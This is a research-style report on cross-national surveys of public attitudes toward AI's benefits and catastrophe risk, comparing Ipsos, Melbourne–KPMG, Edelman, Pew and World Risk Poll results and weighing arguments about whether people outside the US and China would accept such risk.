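# Cross-national survey evidence on acceptance of AI risks and benefits

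## The claim that most of the world would reject AI catastrophe risk

People in dozens of countries have answered international surveys about whether they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to help or harm them. The best-known finding is that opinion varies by region. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, the fifth yearly study by the polling company Ipsos, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely than people elsewhere to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

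Critics of the AI industry often argue or assume that most of the world's people would refuse the risk of AI catastrophe if asked. Catastrophe here means that advanced AI causes human extinction, or deaths and collapse on a global scale. Public optimism about AI in Asia may be evidence against the critics' claim, depending on who answered the surveys, what the pollsters asked, and how they combined results from countries of very different sizes.

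### The argument and the people who make it

The argument is roughly as follows. A handful of companies in the United States and China build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A catastrophe caused by such a system would reach everyone, including people who had never used it. Roughly four in five people live outside those two countries, and they may gain rather little because the companies, their profits and most of the taxes they pay are elsewhere. People who stand to gain little do not usually accept a serious chance of death, so most of humanity would reject the risk.

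Parts of this argument are hardly controversial. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, starts from the two countries' lead in AI and treats it as a problem for everyone else. AI companies also acknowledge the danger. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The disputed claims are that most of the world would gain little from AI and that it would reject the risk.

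The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the moral argument behind this claim in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model would put at risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar complaint to AFP in February 2026, when he accused governments of letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

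These are complaints that nobody asked the public, and they don't predict what people would have answered. The philosopher Émile Torres does, arguing in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise, and that people of every nation should have a say. But the polls in the essay are mostly American, including a Glassdoor survey of US employees and a Pew survey of US adults. They show discontent in one of the two countries that build the technology, but don't cover countries such as Nigeria or Brazil.

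Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. That may well be right, but a public can misjudge its interests or disagree that the danger is real. Public opinion also has a formal role in some proposals. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty, quotes this condition. The condition doesn't specify whose buy-in counts or how to measure it.

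Governments' positions on AI do not show what their publics think. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recounts that in the same week that Amodei spoke, Finland and Norway brought together a group of 22 countries to declare that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected the idea of governing it internationally. The declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), acknowledges AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies before it turns to the dangers. Twenty-two signatures out of 193 UN members do not establish a majority view among states, let alone among people, and the absence of a signature does not show consent. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes the governments of the Global South as watching from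 the sidelines while American companies agree with the White House to police themselves.

### Developer and non-developer countries

The claim concerns people outside the United States and China, the two countries that build frontier AI. In this report, "developer countries" means those two, and "non-developer countries" means all others. Non-developer countries are not the same as developing countries, since China still describes itself as a developing country but is a developer country here. Germany is rich and industrial, but no German company builds frontier models, so the claim covers Germans.

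Enthusiasm in China, however great, is not evidence against a claim about everybody else, and pessimism in Germany supports the claim even though Germans are not poor. The usual comparisons, Asia with the West or poor countries with rich ones, don't divide countries in the same way. A figure for North America, for example, combines the United States with Canada, which belong in different groups here.

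The distinction between developer and non-developer countries is also not always clear. Three Indian companies launched their own models during the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). India is still a non-developer country under this definition because the strongest systems come from elsewhere, but its companies hope to share in the profits.

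### The reply that poorer countries want AI

In that same speech, Narendra Modi divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it, and he put India in the second group. He presented AI as a way to empower the Global South. This is the political version of the reply to the claim, which is that people in poorer countries have problems now that AI might solve and that Western worries should not hold them back. But Modi was not discussing extinction, and he wanted humans to keep command of the technology, so the speech is weak evidence that Indians would accept a risk of losing that command.

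The economist Charles Jones does discuss extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption *c*. For the United States Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and consumption to be about $40,000, which makes *v* about 6. If AI brought growth of 10% a year, an average American should therefore tolerate a yearly extinction risk of up to 10/6, or about 1.7%.

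In the model, *v* rises with consumption, so poor people have a lower *v* and should tolerate more risk, because extra money does more for them. For someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American, and assuming logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being), the value of a year of life falls from 6 to about 3.7 years' consumption. The tolerable risk rises from 1.7% to about 2.7% a year.

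The difference is real but modest, and it becomes hard to interpret under other assumptions. When Jones assumes that the benefit of extra money tails off faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2, which he finds more plausible for gambles of this kind), the formula becomes *v* = 7*c* − 1, with American consumption set at 1. *v* then reaches zero at a seventh of the American level, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the model implies that the many people living below that line are no better off alive than dead, which is absurd. Jones notes that there are reasons for *v* not to fall below 1. So the direction of his result is plausible, but the model is a poor guide to how much risk people in the poorest countries would accept.

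The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about health. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die anyway without it. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and that, other things equal, they should want it sooner. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent.

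These arguments don't refute the claim, for two reasons. First, Jones applies the same growth rate to everyone, which assumes away the worry that people in countries that don't develop AI will gain little. Bostrom grants that citizens of the leading country might benefit more, but sets the matter aside. Second, both describe what would be prudent for people, given certain values and facts. Bostrom warns in a footnote that people's stated preferences may differ, because they hold different beliefs about the danger, care about their grandchildren, or misjudge their own interests. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a SIEPR interview published by Stanford, Jones observes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does, which is a point in the critics' favour.

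### Four things a survey might measure

What people would say is an empirical matter, and a survey could approach it in four ways.

A survey could ask whether people expect AI to bring benefits. The best-known example is the Ipsos statement that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks (the benefits item). A survey could also ask whether people feel worried, as Ipsos does with the statement that such products and services make the respondent nervous (the nervousness item). It could ask how likely people think a catastrophe is. Or it could ask whether they would take a gamble, such as whether companies should go ahead with advanced AI if it would double the respondent's income within twenty years but had a 2% chance of killing everyone.

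Only the gamble question tests the claim directly, and answers to the other questions do not determine the answer to it. A nurse in Jakarta who likes her translation app and fears a little for her job might agree with the benefits item, yet put the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty and be unwilling to knowingly accept even one in a thousand. Her seriously ill neighbour, who finds AI products irritating, might disagree with the benefits item but readily take the gamble for the sake of a cure. People can also expect benefits and feel worried at the same time. Ipsos found nearly as many people nervous as excited in 2026, and often they were the same people.

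Answers to the gamble can be expressed as a break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still prefer the gamble to going without its benefits. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed something close to this in 2023, called it the "Faust parameter" and gave his own as 2%. Häggström also points out that if 2% were acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and the risks would accumulate. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity survives would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or slightly under one half. A survey question would therefore have to specify whether the risk covers a single model or the whole future of AI.

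That difficulty partly explains why pollsters ask about benefits and worry every year but rarely about catastrophe. "Does this make you nervous?" takes a few seconds, translates reasonably well and refers to products that many people have used. A question about a gamble has to specify a probability, a benefit, a date and what happens otherwise, and each choice can change the answer. Many respondents will never have considered the matter and will give a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot. Sponsors probably matter too. Google, which pays for one of the largest surveys, has obvious reasons to ask who uses AI and fewer to ask what risk of catastrophe people would accept. There was also little public demand for such questions because, according to Axios, extinction odds were an esoteric subject until September 2026.

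University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asks whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, but doesn't specify which benefits or risks. Although the question sounds like it is about accepting a gamble, a respondent can sensibly answer it with online fraud in mind.

### Samples, averages and the main surveys

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Interviewers might visit randomly chosen households or dial random telephone numbers. Because the chances are known, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by luck alone. Probability sampling is slow and expensive, especially across many countries.

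An online panel is a group of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster selects members to match the population in age, sex and region, then weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. This method is cheap and fast, but it cannot reach people who are offline or never joined. Weighting cannot correct for their absence if their views differ from those of panel members of the same age and sex.

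A country average is a mean or median that counts each surveyed country equally, whatever its population. Suppose 70% of people in India and 40% in New Zealand agreed with a statement. The country average would be 55%. A population-weighted share, which counts each country in proportion to its population, would be almost exactly 70%, because India has nearly 300 times as many people as New Zealand. A claim about most people in the world requires a population-weighted share, but pollsters generally publish country averages.

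Most of the international comparisons come from five survey series. Commentators cite the Ipsos AI Monitor most, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, opens its chapter on public opinion with it. Ipsos also runs a separate survey for Google and released the third wave in January (Ipsos, 2026). The third series is the Melbourne and KPMG study. The other two, which use probability samples, are the Pew Research Center's global attitudes survey and the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. None of the questions below mentions extinction or gives a probability.

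| Survey | Date | Countries | Sample | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Yearly, 2022–2026 | 30 in 2025 | Online panel | Do products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks? Do they make you nervous? |
| Ipsos for Google | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 17, then 21 | Online panel | Have you used AI in the past year? Does advancing AI matter more than protecting the industries it affects? |
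| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 2025 | 47 | Online panel | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? Does AI need regulation? |
| Pew Research Center | 2025 | 25 | Probability sample | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? |
| World Risk Poll | 2019, 2021 | More than 100 | Probability sample | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in your country over the next 20 years? |

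## Online surveys in which Asian and lower-income countries are more optimistic

The 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries, shows that the regional divide over AI's benefits extends to how people feel about it. Ipsos reports that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to say that AI products and services excite them, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to say that AI makes them nervous.

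Other recent work has similar findings. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for the polling company Gallup that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, while worry is high in Western ones. Stanford HAI identifies Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, but Ipsos supplies part of its data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

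There is little doubt that a regional difference exists, but it is harder to say what it consists of. "Optimism" can mean expecting benefits, feeling excited, trusting the technology or not worrying about it, and a country can score high on one of these and low on another.

### Excitement and nervousness are separate scales

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in two separate statements, so people can agree with both. In a country where 70% of people are excited, the share who are nervous could be 20% or 70%. Describing Asia as excited and Europe as nervous wrongly treats the two feelings as opposite ends of one scale.

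Both statements concern products and services, and most of the other questions are similarly practical. On average across the 32 countries, 54% of people told Ipsos that such products had changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five. Among workers, 62% said AI had saved them time in the past year.

One question did mention a specific downside, and 49% of respondents thought AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs, while 39% disagreed. Disagreement was more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The regional divide therefore appears even when the question includes a downside, although environmental damage from AI is very different from a risk of extinction.

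### Countries differ more in hope than in worry

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, has the widest coverage of the online surveys and reports scores for every country. It surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The research company Dynata supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents per country from its panels, and in most countries the sample matched the population by age, gender and region. Because the national samples are similar in size, the overall results are close to a simple average of the country results.

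Each respondent answered about one of four things: AI in general, generative AI (tools such as chatbots), AI in human resources, or AI in healthcare. On average, 52% of people were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42% to 45% for the other three. Most of the study's results combine all four, so a figure for "trust in AI" partly reflects what people think of AI in healthcare.

The researchers noticed that countries fell into two groups and adopted the International Monetary Fund's division into advanced and emerging economies, which puts 17 of the 47 countries in the emerging group. These are their main comparisons:

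| Share of respondents who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| are willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| accept its use at least moderately | 65% | 84% |
| expect benefits from it | 79% | 90% |
| feel optimistic | 61% | 82% |
| feel excited | 51% | 74% |
| feel worried | 64% | 56% |
| are concerned about negative outcomes | 79% | 78% |
| think the benefits outweigh the risks | 38% | 50% |

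People in emerging economies are more hopeful about AI than people in advanced ones, but not much less worried. The gap is 21 points for optimism and 23 for excitement, but only 8 for worry, and there is no gap in concern about negative outcomes. The greater hope in emerging economies is not due to people there having seen less go wrong. Among people with experience of the application they answered about, 46% in emerging economies and 40% in advanced ones had experienced or observed negative outcomes. For job losses, the figures were 46% and 34%.

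The 13 negative outcomes that Gillespie and colleagues listed were everyday ones, including hacking, misinformation, loss of human contact, deskilling and job loss, and none resembles AI catastrophe. The researchers drew up the list after pilot surveys in Britain, the United States and Australia, so it may also leave out worries particular to other countries.

Overall, 72% of respondents accepted the use of AI, but only a third reported high acceptance. The 72% includes everyone who accepted AI "moderately", which the researchers interpret as a sign of ambivalence, so the figure needs careful reading in arguments about consent, where it could easily be cited.

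The "emerging" countries are also only a rough proxy for poor ones. The group includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are wealthy, and no country as poor as Mozambique took part. Graduates were overrepresented in the panels from emerging economies, but the differences between the two groups of countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education.

Excluding China, which develops AI, lowers the average share of people in emerging economies who think the benefits outweigh the risks only from 50% to 49%. The average for advanced economies stays at 38% when the United States is excluded.

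More importantly, the emerging economies differ from one another on this question. In eight of them, a majority thought the benefits outweigh the risks: Nigeria, China, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Türkiye. The other nine are all in Latin America or Eastern Europe and average 42%, just four points above the advanced economies. Hungary, at 37%, is level with Germany and the United Kingdom.

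### Countries that change rank when the question changes

The next table gives scores from Gillespie and colleagues for twelve countries. Trust runs from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Expected benefits and concern about risks run from 1 to 5. The last column is the percentage who think the benefits outweigh the risks.

| Country | Economy | Trust | Expected benefits | Concern about risks | Benefits outweigh risks |
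|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Emerging | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 74% |
| China | Emerging | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 69% |
| India | Emerging | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 55% |
| South Korea | Advanced | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 49% |
| Norway | Advanced | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 45% |
| Brazil | Emerging | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 44% |
| Poland | Emerging | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Japan | Advanced | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 41% |
| Colombia | Emerging | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 39% |
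| Germany | Advanced | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 37% |
| United States | Advanced | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 35% |
| Australia | Advanced | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 30% |

Nigeria and India rank near the top on every question, and Australia ranks near the bottom on most. Many of the countries in between change rank considerably from one question to the next.

Japan does not fit a simple contrast between Asia and the West. Only about a quarter of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, a level that only Finland shared. Seventy percent were worried and 37% were excited, whereas 75% were excited in neighboring South Korea, which is also rich. Yet Japan and China tied for the lowest average concern about the 13 listed risks among the 47 countries, and a larger share of Japanese than of Americans, Germans or Australians thought that the benefits outweigh the risks. Japanese respondents seem uneasy about AI without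 being especially alarmed by any particular harm. Differences in how people in each country use answer scales may partly explain this.

Brazilians were both optimistic and worried about AI. Three quarters were worried, and their average worry score of 3.2 out of 5 tied with Germany's as the highest among the 17 countries for which the study reports one. But Brazil ranked 9th of the 47 countries for optimism, while Germany ranked 31st. Over 80% of Chinese respondents were also optimistic, but only 43% were worried.

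Latin America's standing relative to other regions changes the most when the question changes. All six Latin American countries in the study scored 3.9 for expected benefits, ahead of China's 3.7. But when Gillespie and colleagues asked people to weigh benefits against risks, an average of 44% across the Latin American countries said the benefits outweigh the risks, close to the overall figure of 42% and 25 points behind China. This is because Latin Americans are also among the people most concerned about what could go wrong with AI. Colombia scored 3.8 for concern, and Argentina, Chile and Mexico scored 3.7, compared with 3.1 for China.

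This matters for interpreting the Ipsos benefits item, on which Latin America is a positive region alongside Asia. People may agree that a product has more benefits than drawbacks without thinking much about its dangers. In the Melbourne study, respondents compared benefits with "risks", a more alarming word than "drawbacks", and could also answer that the two were balanced, as 26% did. The question was also about the balance "for you personally". A Colombian who expects great things from AI and also fears it a good deal could consistently agree with the Ipsos statement and choose "balanced" in the Melbourne study.

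The same differences probably explain why the two surveys differ on how many countries have a majority that sees a net benefit from AI. According to Stanford HAI, majorities in most countries say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the Melbourne study, majorities said the benefits outweigh the risks in only 8 of 47 countries. The choice of countries may also contribute, since Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in the Melbourne study.

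Gillespie and colleagues point out that fewer than half of respondents in every country thought the risks outweigh the benefits, and they take this to mean that most people everywhere acknowledge AI's benefits. That reading is generous, because in 39 of the 47 countries there was also no majority for the view that the benefits outweigh the risks. When a quarter of people choose the middle option, neither view needs to have a majority.

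### Trusting AI and wanting more of it

The public relations firm Edelman asks about both trust in AI and enthusiasm for its spread. Its most recent detailed figures come from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a smaller online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. They used a separate five-point scale to say whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI.

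| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Reject its growing use | Trust AI, ages 18–34 | Trust AI, ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 10% | 88% | 86% |
| Brazil | 67% | 35% | 24% | 68% | 60% |
| Germany | 39% | 16% | 42% | 53% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 18% | 46% | 59% | 18% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 49% | 40% | 23% |

China and Brazil are well ahead of the three Western countries on both questions, as the other surveys suggest. But support differs greatly between the two questions. Two thirds of Brazilians trust AI, but only about a third embrace its growing use, and another 41% take neither side. None of the three non-developer countries here (Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom) has a majority that embraces this growth.

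People can also trust AI and still feel that they had no choice about it. Edelman asked whether generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among people who trust AI, 49% in Brazil and 85% in China agreed. The Chinese figure is so high that some of it may be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Even so, trust in a technology isn't good evidence that people think they agreed to it.

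The gap in trust in AI between Brazil and the United Kingdom is mostly among older people. It is 42 points among people aged 55 and over, but only 9 among people under 35. Britons under 35 are about as likely to trust AI as Brazilians aged 55 and over.

Germany is 7 points ahead of the United States in Edelman's trust figures but behind it in the Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues, with an average of 3.5 against 3.8. Edelman asked how much people trusted the technology, whereas the Melbourne study measured whether they would rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. Germans may object more to sharing their data than to the technology itself. Opinion could also have changed in the roughly ten months between the surveys.

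In Edelman's October poll, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, but Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), published a few months earlier, put the figure at 72%. The American figure was 32% both times. The 15-point change in China is far larger than the sampling error of roughly 3 points that Edelman gives for each country, so either Chinese opinion shifted quickly or the question or the sample was different. China leads the United States by a wide margin in both polls, but a 5-point difference between two countries is weak evidence that their opinions differ. Answers also depend heavily on what people are asked to trust. In the earlier publication, 76% of people globally trusted the technology sector to do what is right, while 49% trusted AI.

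### Poorer countries are more hopeful, but poorer people are not

Within countries, the surveys mostly suggest that poorer people are less keen on AI, so poverty itself may not explain the greater optimism in lower-income countries. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in AI among people with higher incomes and university degrees. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 70% of higher-income workers said that AI had saved them time, compared with 60% of those in middle-income households and 54% in low-income ones.

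Edelman asked about this most directly, by having respondents choose which of two outcomes was more likely. One was that "people like me will be left behind" and would see no real advantages from generative AI. The shares who chose it, by household income within each country, were as follows:

| Country | Bottom quarter | Middle half | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 33% | 35% | 22% |
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% |
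| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 60% | 38% |
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% |

In four of the five countries, pessimism falls steadily as income rises. Brazil is a partial exception because its poorest and middle-income groups were almost equally pessimistic.

This fits poorly with the argument that poorer people should accept more risk from AI because they have more to gain. Poor people in rich countries would gain more from extra money than their richer neighbours, but they are less likely to expect AI to bring them any. Low income alone probably doesn't explain why Nigerians and Indians are hopeful.

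Brazil has no frontier AI company, yet about two thirds of its poorest respondents expected AI to bring real advantages to people like themselves. This conflicts with the argument of the AI industry's critics, which assumes that people outside the developer countries would gain little. The respondents may be wrong, but if they were asked to accept a risk in return for AI's benefits, many would not start out believing that the benefits go to other people. In the United Kingdom, most people outside the top quarter of earners would start out with that belief.

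## Representative samples from Pew and the World Risk Poll

The online surveys by Ipsos, Melbourne and Edelman miss a large part of the population in lower-income countries. The Pew Research Center and Gallup use probability samples, which include villagers, older people and others who would not join an online panel. Both organisations found much less enthusiasm for AI in lower-income countries than the online surveys did.

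### How Pew surveyed 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's latest international survey on the subject. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, or about 1,180 per country, and asked 5,023 Americans the same questions in June. China did not take part, so the United States is the only developer country in the survey.

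Pew interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye, and by telephone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and the ten European countries. In Australia and the United States, it used panels that people cannot sign up for as they can for a commercial panel. The American panel recruits its members from a random sample of home addresses.

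Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Unlike the two Ipsos statements, this question makes people weigh one feeling against the other. It has no option for people who feel neither, some of whom presumably chose "equally".

In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The more excited group was not the largest in any country, and its highest share was 29%, in Israel.

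### Concern, excitement and missing answers

The next two tables combine these results with people's awareness of AI, using figures from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The first covers the nine surveyed countries that the World Bank classes as middle-income. The survey included no low-income countries. "No answer" means that people did not know how they felt or refused to say. The averages give each country equal weight.

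| Lower-income countries | Heard a lot about AI | Heard nothing | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 22% | 30% | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% |
| Argentina | 24% | 28% | 13% | 39% | 41% | 6% |
| Mexico | 19% | 27% | 13% | 35% | 47% | 6% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 43% | 14% | 32% | 49% | 5% |
| Kenya | 12% | 49% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% |
| South Africa | 30% | 34% | 18% | 30% | 42% | 10% |
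| Türkiye | 19% | 25% | 19% | 26% | 35% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 32% | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 14% | 35% | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Average | 19% | 34% | 16% | 32% | 41% | 12% |

| High-income countries | Heard a lot about AI | Heard nothing | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |
| Italy | 45% | 9% | 12% | 50% | 37% | 2% |
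| Australia | 44% | 3% | 13% | 49% | 38% | 0% |
| Greece | 34% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 39% | 3% |
| Canada | 41% | 8% | 9% | 45% | 45% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 10% | 13% | 39% | 46% | 2% |
| Spain | 30% | 14% | 19% | 39% | 38% | 3% |
| Poland | 34% | 13% | 15% | 37% | 42% | 6% |
| France | 52% | 8% | 15% | 35% | 49% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 46% | 10% | 16% | 34% | 48% | 1% |
| Hungary | 38% | 8% | 18% | 33% | 47% | 2% |
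| Sweden | 46% | 8% | 22% | 31% | 45% | 2% |
| Germany | 51% | 4% | 17% | 29% | 53% | 1% |
| Japan | 53% | 11% | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
| Israel | 36% | 18% | 29% | 21% | 34% | 16% |
| South Korea | 21% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |
| Average | 41% | 10% | 16% | 36% | 45% | 3% |

On average, 16% of people were excited in both the lower-income and the rich countries. People in the lower-income countries were somewhat less concerned (32% against 36%), but far more of them gave no answer. Most of the gap disappears among those who did answer, with concern averaging about 35% in the lower-income countries and 37% in the rich ones.

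Lower concern than in the United States did not always come with much more excitement, and India is the clearest case. Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, 31 points fewer than in the United States, but they were just 6 points more likely than Americans to be mainly excited and 1 point more likely to choose "equally". The share who gave no answer was 25 points higher. In Indonesia, concern was 18 points lower than in the United States, but excitement was only 4 points higher, and mixed answers made up most of the difference. Nigeria comes closest to the picture of an eager developing country. Nigerians were twice as likely as Americans to be mainly excited, but only one in five were, and slightly more were mainly concerned.

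In fact, mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned ones in only two of the 25 countries, South Korea and Israel, and both are rich.

The Latin American results look quite different from those of the online surveys. Brazilians were optimistic and worried in the Melbourne study, but in Pew's survey they were almost as concerned as Americans and no more excited. When Pew asked which feeling was stronger, nearly five times as many Brazilians chose concern as excitement.

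Missing answers may partly reflect how Pew conducted the interviews. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine lower-income countries and in Israel, where 16% gave no answer, by far the highest share in any rich country. But the method can't fully explain the missing answers, because only 5% or 6% gave no answer in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Indonesia, where interviews were also face to face.

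### Opinions from people who had never heard of AI

Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. In Kenya, half of adults had heard nothing about it. In India, 35% had heard nothing and another 19% did not answer, so fewer than half said they had heard even a little. South Korea is an exception among rich countries, since only 21% had heard a lot, a smaller share than in Brazil.

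Pew found that 34% of South Africans had heard nothing about AI. A separate national survey of more than 3,000 people supports this figure. *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025) reports that most South Africans could not relate to AI in meaningful ways.

Many of these people answered the question about feelings anyway. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% gave no answer about how it made them feel, so at least 39% of Kenyan adults expressed a feeling about a technology they had never heard of. The same subtraction gives at least 38% in Indonesia and 25% in Brazil, but only 9% in India, because Indians who had not heard of AI were more inclined to leave the question unanswered.

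Many of these answers are probably non-attitudes. Pew did tell respondents, in its question about awareness, that AI is designed to learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. But a farmer outside Kisumu who hears this description might reasonably say he is equally excited and concerned without having formed a view that either side could rely on much in an argument about consent.

In many countries, people who had heard more about AI were also more likely to be mainly excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. People who were online almost constantly were also more likely than others to be mainly excited. In Greece, 20% of these users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who were online less often. In about half of the countries, people with less education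 were more likely to be mainly concerned.

A survey that reaches only internet users will tend to find more excitement than one that reaches everyone, and the gap should be largest in countries where the fewest people are online. The link between awareness and enthusiasm does not show that learning more about AI would make people in Kenya or India more enthusiastic. People may follow AI because they already like it, and the United States has high awareness but very little excitement.

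In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. The figures changed little from the year before, and they cover only the United States, a country that develops AI.

### The World Risk Poll and its question about AI

Pew surveyed nine lower-income countries, while the World Risk Poll covers dozens, including some of the poorest in the world. Gallup conducts the World Risk Poll every two years as a block of about ten minutes of questions within the Gallup World Poll. In 2019 Gallup interviewed 154,195 people aged 15 and over in 142 countries and territories, and in 2021 it interviewed 125,911 in 121.

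According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), Gallup selects 100 to 125 small areas in countries with face-to-face interviews, giving more populous areas a greater chance of selection where it has population data. The interviewer begins at a preset address, turns right and tries every third household. A computer picks one person at random from a list of everyone in the household who is old enough. If that person refuses, the interviewer must try another household rather than interview someone else in the same one. Gallup used face-to-face interviews in 93 of the 140 countries and territories in the latest wave, and telephone interviews in 46. In China it has used volunteers from commercial web panels since 2023, but it asked its questions about AI before then.

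Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, three Oxford researchers who analysed the 2019 data, note that the response rate was 80% in Middle and Western Africa but only 6% in North America. Nonresponse is therefore a bigger concern for the North American samples, because the few people who took part may differ from the 94% who did not in ways that weighting can't correct.

The AI question was whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions, "often known as artificial intelligence", would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years. This wording is closer than Ipsos's "products and services" to the kind of AI that critics fear, but neither mentions catastrophe.

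*World Risk Poll Questions* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025) shows that the wording changed between the two waves. In 2019 people were asked about AI alongside genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021 the question stood alone, described machines that decide "on their own", and followed a question about whether people would feel safe in a self-driving car. Worldwide, 65% said they would not feel safe in one.

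The published questionnaires for 2023 and 2025 contain no question about AI, although a note beside the 2019 question implies that Gallup repeated it in 2023. The results below therefore come from two earlier waves, both conducted before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people had by then knowingly talked to an AI that could hold a conversation.

### Results by region in 2019 and 2021

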